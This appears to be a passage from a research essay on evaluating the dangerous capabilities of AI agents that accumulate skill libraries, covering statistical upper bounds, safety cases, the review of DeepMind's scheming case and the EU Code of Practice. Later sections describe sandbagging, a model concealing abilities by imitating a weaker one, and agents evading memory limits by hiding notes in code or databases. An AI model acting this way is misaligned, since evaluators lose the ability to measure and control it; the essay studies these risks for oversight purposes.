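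*Skill∞*, by Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), is the study that found a real reversal. The researchers gave an agent written instructions for improving skills. The agent read records of how a skill had performed, proposed up to four new versions, tested them with an automatic grader, and submitted them to a separate reviewer. The agent had first used the same procedure to improve the instructions themselves. One model, GPT-6 Luna, both improved the skills and used them, so no stronger model supplied the knowledge.

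On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the agent succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills, 56.4% with the benchmark's human-written skills, and 60.7% with the skills from this procedure. The order stayed the same with another model or another harness. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, human-written skills had done best on SkillsBench as a whole. Tao and colleagues' result came partly from the better instructions, since the agent scored only 55.9% with the original ones.

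SkillsBench's contributors had to leave out details specific to any one task, and they didn't tune their skills to GPT-6 Luna the way a red team would. The agent built up task-specific knowledge using feedback from a grader. A determined red team might have beaten the agent. Still, the result means that we can't assume a library will outperform an agent's own accumulated knowledge just because experts wrote it.

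The choice of skills matters most on 19 tasks that the agent never solved, either without skills or with the human-written ones. With the skills from the new procedure, it solved them 30.5% of the time. A test seeded with the human-written skills would have led evaluators to conclude that the agent couldn't do any of these tasks. Some of the zero scores may be due to luck, since a skill that works one time in ten will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

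### Testing dominance on harmless tasks

Testing dominance on a dangerous ability would require letting many copies of an agent practice that ability for a long time. Evaluators can instead use harmless proxy families, groups of related tasks that resemble the dangerous ones in length, tools and feedback. If evaluators are concerned that an agent could break into computer networks, one family might involve finding faults in unfamiliar networks.

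For each family, the red team writes a library under the same rules and time limit as for the real test. Several copies of the agent build their own libraries within the learning budget. Evaluators use one set of tasks to pick the best of these, then compare it with the red team's library on fresh tasks:

```
gap = score of the best self-accumulated library
      − score of the seeded library
```

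A gap above zero is a reversal, which means that the seeded score would have been too low for that family.

The test needs many copies because it is meant to find an unusually good one. If evaluators run m copies, the chance that at least one lands in the top 5% of all possible copies is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for ten copies and 95% for 59. With 59 copies, 20 families and the database agent's budget of 2,000 tasks, the agents would have to attempt 2.36 million tasks. Most evaluators will have to use fewer copies or a shorter learning period.

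Evaluators also need enough runs to tell a real reversal from chance. In Zhang's example, two versions of an agent each succeed half the time on every task. If evaluators run each version three times per task, a given version will appear worse than the other on about 34% of the tasks. Evaluators should therefore count a reversal only when the difference holds across a whole family of tasks, and decide beforehand how large it must be.

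Even a clean result is of little use without a further premise, which is that the order will stay the same on dangerous tasks and over longer periods. Tao and colleagues' results by field show why this is uncertain:

| Field (number of tasks) | Human-written skills | Skills the agent improved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering (14) | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media production (9) | 68.9% | 84.4% |
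| Industrial systems (11) | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work (14) | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 68.6% | 51.4% |

The agent's skills beat the human-written ones in four fields, including mathematics and software, tied in one, and lost in three, including science and finance. An evaluator's conclusion about whether agents beat experts could therefore have depended on which fields were tested. The human-written skills did best relative to the agent's in cybersecurity, which is somewhat reassuring for a test of hacking ability, but seven tasks are too few to rely on.

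Feedback may explain some of the variation between fields. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure needs automatic graders, so it suits work whose answers a program can check. A proxy family with quick, reliable feedback will favor the agent more than a dangerous task whose mistakes are discovered weeks later. If the proxy has poor feedback, the experts' result could look like a safer upper bound than it is.

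The agent's learning budget also matters. On a subset of tasks that had benefited from the procedure, the success rate was 47.5% when the agent could try one new version of each skill and 82.5% when it could try eight, and it rose with every doubling of the budget. If an expert's skills had scored 60% on those tasks, they would have outperformed the agent's skills at the smallest budget but not at the largest. When the gap between the two narrows as the budget grows, the agent's skills may eventually overtake the expert's.

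### A formal parallel from milestone tests

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of premise for another type of test. In that test, evaluators divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state just before each one. If the agent fails every time, the evaluators have a clean sheet. The researchers worked out what a clean sheet implies about an agent that keeps trying after release.

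Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' limits hold only if the released agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before and whatever is in its memory. They call this step from test to release the "transport assumption", and say that the test does not check it and that it can fail if the agent improves across attempts. It is close to the dominance assumption, with the prepared state in place of the seeded one.

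A limit on the average success rate at each milestone isn't enough to bound the success rate on the whole task. Suppose one copy in ten discovers a trick that gets it past every milestone, while the other nine never pass any. If evaluators test each milestone with fresh copies, they will measure a 10% success rate on each. For a task with two milestones, they might multiply these rates and conclude that 1% of copies can finish. The true figure is 10%, because the same copies pass both.

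How much an agent retains after a failure also makes a great difference. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed a 2024 test in which two early Gemini models had failed ten times at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make, counting each try at a milestone as one, while they remained 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was below 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Persistent memory probably moves an agent toward the second case, since the agent can record how it passed a milestone and do it again.

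### What the numbers allow

Suppose the seeded agent attempts 60 dangerous tasks, drawn independently from the set that matters, and fails them all. Its true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power of 60. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that we can't reasonably rule out:

```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%
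```

If the true rate were above 4.9%, a run of 60 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a count of reversals across proxy families. When there are some reversals, p is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

| Result | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in 60 independent runs | 0% | 4.9% |
| No reversals in 20 independent families | 0% | 13.9% |
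| Three reversals in 20 independent families | 15% | 34.4% |

Statisticians call these Clopper–Pearson limits. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to harmful output and notes that such limits are correct only up to the chosen level of confidence. A 95% limit will be too low in up to one evaluation in 20.

The 4.9% limit applies only to the state that the evaluators tested. However many times they repeat the run, they can't use it to limit the agent's success rate with a different library, so the reversal rate matters. Twenty families are too few to put a tight limit on that rate. Even if the experts win in all 20, the agent could still beat them in almost one family in seven overall. To bring the limit on the reversal rate below 5%, evaluators would need 59 families without a reversal.

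A reversal rate also doesn't measure how large the reversals are. If the danger threshold is 40% and the expert-seeded score is near 10%, an agent that beats the experts by one point is still far below the threshold, but one that beats them by 35 points would cross it. Evaluators can therefore also record the largest gap. If the 20 families and the dangerous one are like random draws from the same population, the dangerous family has a one-in-21 chance (about 5%) of having the largest gap. Adding the largest gap from the 20 families to the seeded score then gives a more cautious estimate.

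For example, suppose the seeded agent fails all 60 dangerous tasks, and the agents' largest win on the proxies was eight percentage points. Zero successes in 60 tasks puts an upper limit of 4.9% on the seeded agent's success rate, and adding the eight points gives an estimate of about 13%. Each part has about a 5% chance of being too low, so the sum has at most about a 10% chance of being too low.

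This calculation relies on the families being comparable. Eight points may not mean the same thing on tasks that the experts' library mostly solves as on tasks where it achieves nothing. On Tao and colleagues' 19 hardest tasks, human-written skills scored zero and the gap was about 30 points, compared with about four overall. The researchers chose those 19 after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, evaluators should choose proxies on which the seeded agent scores about as low as it does on the dangerous tasks.

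### Why related tasks weaken the limits

All of these limits assume that task outcomes are independent, but real tasks often come in groups. For example, evaluators might write six basic tasks and make ten versions of each. If the agent fails one version, it will probably fail the others for the same reason, so 60 failures are weaker evidence than 60 failures on unrelated tasks would be.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests made from templates:

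```
design effect         = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = n / design effect
```

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the average number of tasks per group, and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ten tasks per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 60 tasks are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the limit rises from 4.9% to about 9%. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 11, and the limit is about 24%. The paper calls this use of an effective sample size a rough approximation, but the correction certainly raises the limit.

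Questions in the same group can be much more alike than that. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial machines, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions. The average ρ was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so 40 questions carried roughly as much information as one independent question. Agent benchmarks have a similar problem. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that tasks in the same application share menus and navigation. When researchers ignore this, their 95% confidence intervals can miss the true value more than half the time.

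The proxy families may be related. If one team wrote all 20 libraries, the families came from five sources, and every family from the same source gave the same result, there would be only five independent observations. The upper limit on the reversal rate after no reversals would then be 45%, not 13.9%.

Statistical corrections work poorly with so few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard methods for grouped data underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups, and that small pilot studies can't measure the similarity within groups precisely enough to plan around it. Collecting more varied families and using several red teams is better than adding tasks to existing families.

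### Picking a winner on the test set

Choosing the best library and reporting its score on the same tasks makes the score too high. Suppose 59 copies of the agent have written libraries that would all score 30% in the long run, and evaluators test each on 60 tasks. The highest score will be about 44% by luck. If the red team's expert-written library truly scores 35%, the agent's best library will appear to beat it by nine points, even though the experts' library is better.

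*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models used 16 tasks to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new tasks. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Stopping at the first success has a similar effect. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise a skill up to five times after failing a task, and stopped as soon as one attempt passed. With GPT-5.5, the number of solved tasks rose from 90 to 143 out of 207. This count isn't the expected success C(s) of the final skill, though it is a fair measure for a system designed to repair a skill for reuse on the same task. An agent with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt would pass at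 least once in six attempts 74% of the time, even if the revisions did nothing. For this reason, Tan and colleagues also reran the skills the system returned.

A safety evaluator might accept an inflated seeded score because it errs on the side of caution, but in a dominance test the same inflation can hide a reversal.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the problems of choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and writing new candidates in response to earlier scores on the same tasks. Ordinary corrections for repeated testing handle the first two problems but not the third, because the test set has partly shaped the candidates. Freezing a single library before the scored test avoids all three.

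Testing on fresh tasks removes the selection bias, but the estimates remain noisy. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 tasks that had played no part in the selection gave the correct gain on average, but individual estimates were off by about six points. Evaluators who want to detect a reversal of three or four points will need several times as many tasks.

### The case that evaluations cannot set upper bounds

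Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no amount of testing of this kind can establish an upper bound. A test can show that a system is able to do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed under those conditions. They say evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a system's full ability, because further training, better software or a new way of using the model might turn a failure into a success.

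In the main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. A later project gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An inability argument based on the first result would have been wrong by a wide margin.

Barnett and Thiergart also point to learning within a task. A system may lack one component of a dangerous skill and pick it up from the material in front of it, which is hard to predict from testing the components separately. They say we should stop thinking of a system as having a fixed set of capabilities if it can learn new abilities by itself. An agent with persistent memory fits that description fairly well.

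They make an exception in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators then need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. This is a demanding standard, but evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. A seeded library that simulates human help must meet the same standard, because the red team has to outdo a human helper. If the agent learns alone, the red team has to outdo the agent itself, which may be able to use abilities that nobody has discovered.

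Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical version of the objection. A system that can tell two inputs apart can always act as if it couldn't, just as someone fluent in French can pretend to know only a few words. But a system that can't tell them apart can't respond to them differently unless it changes what it perceives. Passing a test therefore puts a lower bound on what the system can distinguish, never an upper bound. If a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, no behavioral test can reveal the difference, and Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behavior alone must assume that the model is cooperating.

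The theorem shows that perfect imitation is possible, but it doesn't show that a real model could achieve it. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a system would have to predict that model's behavior on every task the evaluators might choose. Imperfect concealment may leave traces, but evaluators would recognize them only if they knew how a truly weak model behaves.

### How far a conditional bound answers the objection

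The best reply is to accept most of this objection and defend the result only as a conditional estimate. Inability arguments have always been conditional. The standard version in *Safety Cases* already rests on the premises that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities and that the red team is about as good as users and the AI system itself at finding ways to cause harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) likewise sets out the assumptions under which a capability test can support such arguments. A developer still has to decide whether to release a system, and an estimate whose premises people have tried hard to disprove is more useful than no estimate.

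The dominance assumption is also narrower than the claim Barnett and Thiergart criticize, which covers anything that might ever improve a model's performance. A seeded test holds the model and harness fixed, and the assumption covers only what the agent could write for itself within a stated budget. The better harness in their GPT-4 Turbo example would fall outside the estimate, so a developer who installed one would have to run the test again. Evaluators can check the narrower assumption by running an agent for 2,000 tasks and seeing what it writes, but they can't test every future invention.

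This reply works reasonably well when the seeded score is far below the danger threshold, the learning period is short enough for evaluators to reproduce, and the proxies closely resemble the dangerous tasks. If the estimate is 13% and the threshold is 40%, for example, being wrong about dominance by ten points would not change the decision. The reply works badly when the estimate is near the threshold, because an ordinary reversal could mean the agent's actual score is above it.

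The reply doesn't address concealment. A model that underperforms on purpose has no reason to do so on harmless proxies, so the experts could win every comparison there without exposing the concealment. On the dangerous tasks, the same model could fail with any library evaluators gave it and use its full ability later. Fine-tuning and studying the model's internals might expose this, but a better library probably wouldn't.

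The result also becomes a weaker upper bound as agents improve. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators can't train a model on examples they don't have, and a red team can't write down methods that no human knows. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that this is already a practical concern, at least for tasks that a program can grade. In their study, an agent using an ordinary model and a modest search solved some tasks that human-written skills hadn't helped it solve at all.

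Barnett and Thiergart are right that a seeded score isn't an upper bound in the usual sense. It can serve as a conditional upper estimate if evaluators publish the learning budget, the results of the dominance test and the reasons for expecting those results to carry over. Without a dominance test, the score only shows what the agent can do with one particular library.

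## What can a safety case claim from such a test?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A seeded test can support one narrow part of that argument, the claim that an agent won't reach a dangerous level of ability through the skills and notes it writes for itself. This claim covers only the ability and conditions that evaluators tested.

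### The argument as linked claims

To get from a test score to that conclusion, a developer has to establish five things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators tested the system that the developer will deploy | A description of the model version, harness, tools, permissions and memory settings | The score describes a different agent |
| The red team put a stated amount of effort into the seeded state | The authors' expertise and hours, their scores on practice tasks, and the frozen library | A low score may only reflect a weak library |
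| The seeded agent stayed below the danger threshold | Results on unseen tasks with an upper confidence limit, checks for refusals and sandbagging, and reasons for the threshold | The inability argument fails, unless the library gave the agent help it could never get in use |
| The seeded state plausibly performs at least as well as any the agent could build | Comparisons with self-accumulated libraries on harmless tasks | The score shows only what the agent can do with one library |
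| The deployed agent stays within the tested conditions | Limits in the harness, and monitoring | The argument lapses until evaluators repeat the test |

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If a developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Some claims are easier to establish than others. A developer can document the red team's effort by publishing its records, but the evidence for the dominance assumption comes from proxy tasks that may not resemble the dangerous ones.

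Evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template for leaving out this step in one place. Safety case writers could easily make the same mistake with the threshold in a seeded test. Even if an agent scores 13%, far below a threshold of 40%, they still have to explain why an agent that scores 39% couldn't do serious harm.

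### What reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

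Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, but they couldn't tell whether the argument was about the model alone or the model with its harness, long-term memory, tools and safeguards.

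The reviewers therefore drew up their own description of the system, with 11 components, including a memory store, safety monitors, and the people who assign and approve work. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. Barrett and colleagues argue that an agent with memory could collect details about its surroundings over many sessions and so gain situational awareness that the model lacked in a short test. They didn't test this experimentally, but it is a plausible example of the cold-start problem.

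The reviewers also questioned whether a model would need much stealth to cause severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Neither accident required stealth, though only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. The same objection applies to a seeded test, because a low score on one ability is little reassurance if the agent can cause the harm without that ability.

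Overall, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make such a decision or meant it as research.

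DeepMind's argument also covered the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this time limit to anything measurable, and that during those months it would be trying to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked. They recommend that developers set validity boundaries, meaning the limits on model version, settings and level of ability beyond which the argument no longer holds. They also recommend that developers list the events that will trigger a new evaluation and monitor the deployed system for them.

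Feakins and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers maintain a safety case from early development until the system is retired. Researchers working on advanced AI have mostly treated the safety case as a justification for release, which is a particularly poor fit for an agent that keeps learning afterward.

### Boundaries for an agent that keeps notes

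The DeepMind review doesn't propose rules for skill libraries, so how its recommendations apply to the bicycle wholesaler's database agent is an inference. The figures here are invented.

The red team wrote its library to match 2,000 tasks of experience. An agent that does 80 tasks a week will reach that total in 25 weeks, so the developer should repeat the test before then. Counting tasks is safer than setting a date, because a busy season could double the workload and halve the time the agent takes to reach 2,000.

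Agents that share notes reach the tested limit much faster. If 50 copies of the agent each do 80 tasks a week and write to one library, together they gain 4,000 tasks of experience a week and pass the limit in half a week. A developer should therefore run a new evaluation before connecting agents that used to keep separate notes, and before letting agents install skills from a public collection.

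A retention limit may not solve the problem if the agent can edit its library. If the harness deletes each note after 30 days, the agent's notes should come from no more than about 340 tasks, but the agent could keep an old lesson indefinitely by copying it into a new file every month. Wiping the whole library at once is more reliable, provided the agent hasn't left notes elsewhere, such as in code comments.

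The size of a library is easy to monitor but a poor measure of an agent's ability, since some large libraries make agents worse. Evaluators can still use it to decide when to look more closely. If the red team tested an agent with 40 notes and the deployed agent has 400, someone should read the new ones and test the agent with them.

A harness update can make the agent more capable even if its notes stay the same. Better retrieval, for instance, could let the agent use the kind of stored advice that rarely reached it in Lorica's example. A new model that inherits an old model's notes could also use them better. After either change, evaluators should test the agent with both its own accumulated library and the red team's.

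The most informative monitoring would be to copy the libraries of some deployed agents every few weeks and test an agent with each copy on the same tasks in isolation. If even one of these agents clearly beats the seeded agent, the dominance assumption is false for that system. The developer would need its customers' permission, because the notes in the libraries may contain business records.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

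The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice explaining how. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume a company following the Code complies with the Act.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimize the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. As examples, the appendix lists adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding (the software around the model) and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Signatories must at least do the following:

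- "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario
- match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access"

The expected use includes products the developer is planning or considering. It also includes known products built on similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model.

Appendix 3.2 doesn't name memory or skills, but its general term "scaffolding" is broad enough to include both. A company selling an agent with persistent memory would struggle to argue that a test without memory matches the expected use. It is less clear what the memory should contain, because an empty one matches the product on its first day but not after six months of use.

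The European Commission's text gives some support for testing the later state. It defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", and it lists the ability to learn new tasks adaptively as a possible source of systemic risk. One could therefore read the requirement about misuse actors as calling for a library that simulates human help, and the requirement about expected use as calling for one that simulates learning alone. However, Appendix 3.2 doesn't explicitly require experts to write either library.

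The Code also requires signatories to update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their justification. Its examples include further training, additional tools and new ways of building the model into products. If a signatory deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and access to tools haven't changed.

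An agent whose notes accumulate gradually doesn't fit these rules well, because no single day brings a deliberate change. A developer could address this under another requirement, to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the database agent, the developer could list exceeding the 2,000-task limit as one of those conditions.

### What developers report

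The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices that eight companies had reported by November 2025 with the Code's requirements. Those practices include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both give a model more opportunity to solve a task, but neither by itself lets the model carry lessons from one task to the next.

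According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's tests for the Gemini 2.5 Pro argument ran the model without a memory store. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, from the same year, included neither memory nor skills. Both predate Agent Skills, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that these models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. To use such a result in the argument above, a reader would also need to know whether the agent had skills or persistent memory during the tests, who wrote them, and whether the agent could add to them. The headline results don't provide this information, and the older OpenAI and DeepMind studies can't provide it for those companies' newest models.

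### How large should the safety margin be?

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a test result and the level it considers dangerous, in case the agent improves later or the test missed something. In a 2024 study, METR tried to measure how much post-training enhancements could improve agents. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised agents' scores on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's own attempts to improve the agents had a smaller effect.

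Those models are long obsolete, but the study showed that developers could base a margin on measured gains. It also suggested that outside evaluators might find much less room for improvement than developers can.

Later practice links margins to particular sources of doubt. The European Commission's Code says a margin must account for possible improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the possible failure of safeguards. Signatories must describe the margin in their reports. METR (2025) also included safety margins in a framework document that draws on the Code.

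Developers have expressed this caution in different ways. DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its models. Barrett and colleagues explain that if a model stays below one, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests won't reach the dangerous level either. In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

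A seeded test can replace part of the margin with a measurement. The 13% estimate from the earlier example already allows for chance and for a better self-written library, but the developer still has to allow for a better harness or further training. If it expects these to add 15 points, the total is 28%, which is 12 points below the 40% threshold.

If the 15 points already include gains from better notes, this calculation counts those gains twice. But the total could also be too low, because a better harness might help the agent use the same library more effectively. The developer should therefore test likely improvements together with the library where possible.

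### When only the seeded agent crosses the threshold

Suppose the database agent scores 15% from a cold start and 60% with the seeded library, and the danger threshold is 40%. The developer could treat the agent as having the dangerous capability, restrict its memory, or investigate whether it could build a comparable library on its own.

The most cautious response is to treat the capability as present. The developer applies the safeguards it would use if the agent had scored 60% from a cold start, or delays the release. This is clearly right if an outsider could write a similar library and give it to the agent. It risks a false alarm if the library contains help that neither the agent nor an attacker could obtain.

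Restricting memory may let the developer keep most of the product's usefulness, but the developer can then no longer make a pure inability argument, because that argument can't rely on safeguards and a memory limit is a safeguard. Barrett and colleagues noticed a similar confusion in DeepMind's case, which was presented as an inability argument but relied partly on human oversight. A developer that relies on a memory limit has to show that the limit works even when someone tries to get around it.

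That may be difficult. A user could save the agent's notes elsewhere and paste them into each new session, and an agent could leave notes in the database it maintains. If the model has open weights, anyone can attach a new memory to it. Evaluators should therefore try to rebuild a useful library despite the restriction and then repeat the seeded test with as much material as they managed to retain.

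Investigating reachability, for instance with rediscovery tests, addresses why the two scores disagree. But it takes time and can't rule out misuse by someone who already knows what the red team knows.

The developer should usually treat the capability as present straight away and investigate with safeguards in place. If the developer hosts the agent, restricting its memory is a useful temporary measure because it is easy to reverse. If copies of the agent cross 40% with libraries they wrote themselves, the safeguards should stay. If long learning runs level off near 25%, and no outsider could plausibly supply the missing notes, the developer has a good reason to relax the safeguards.
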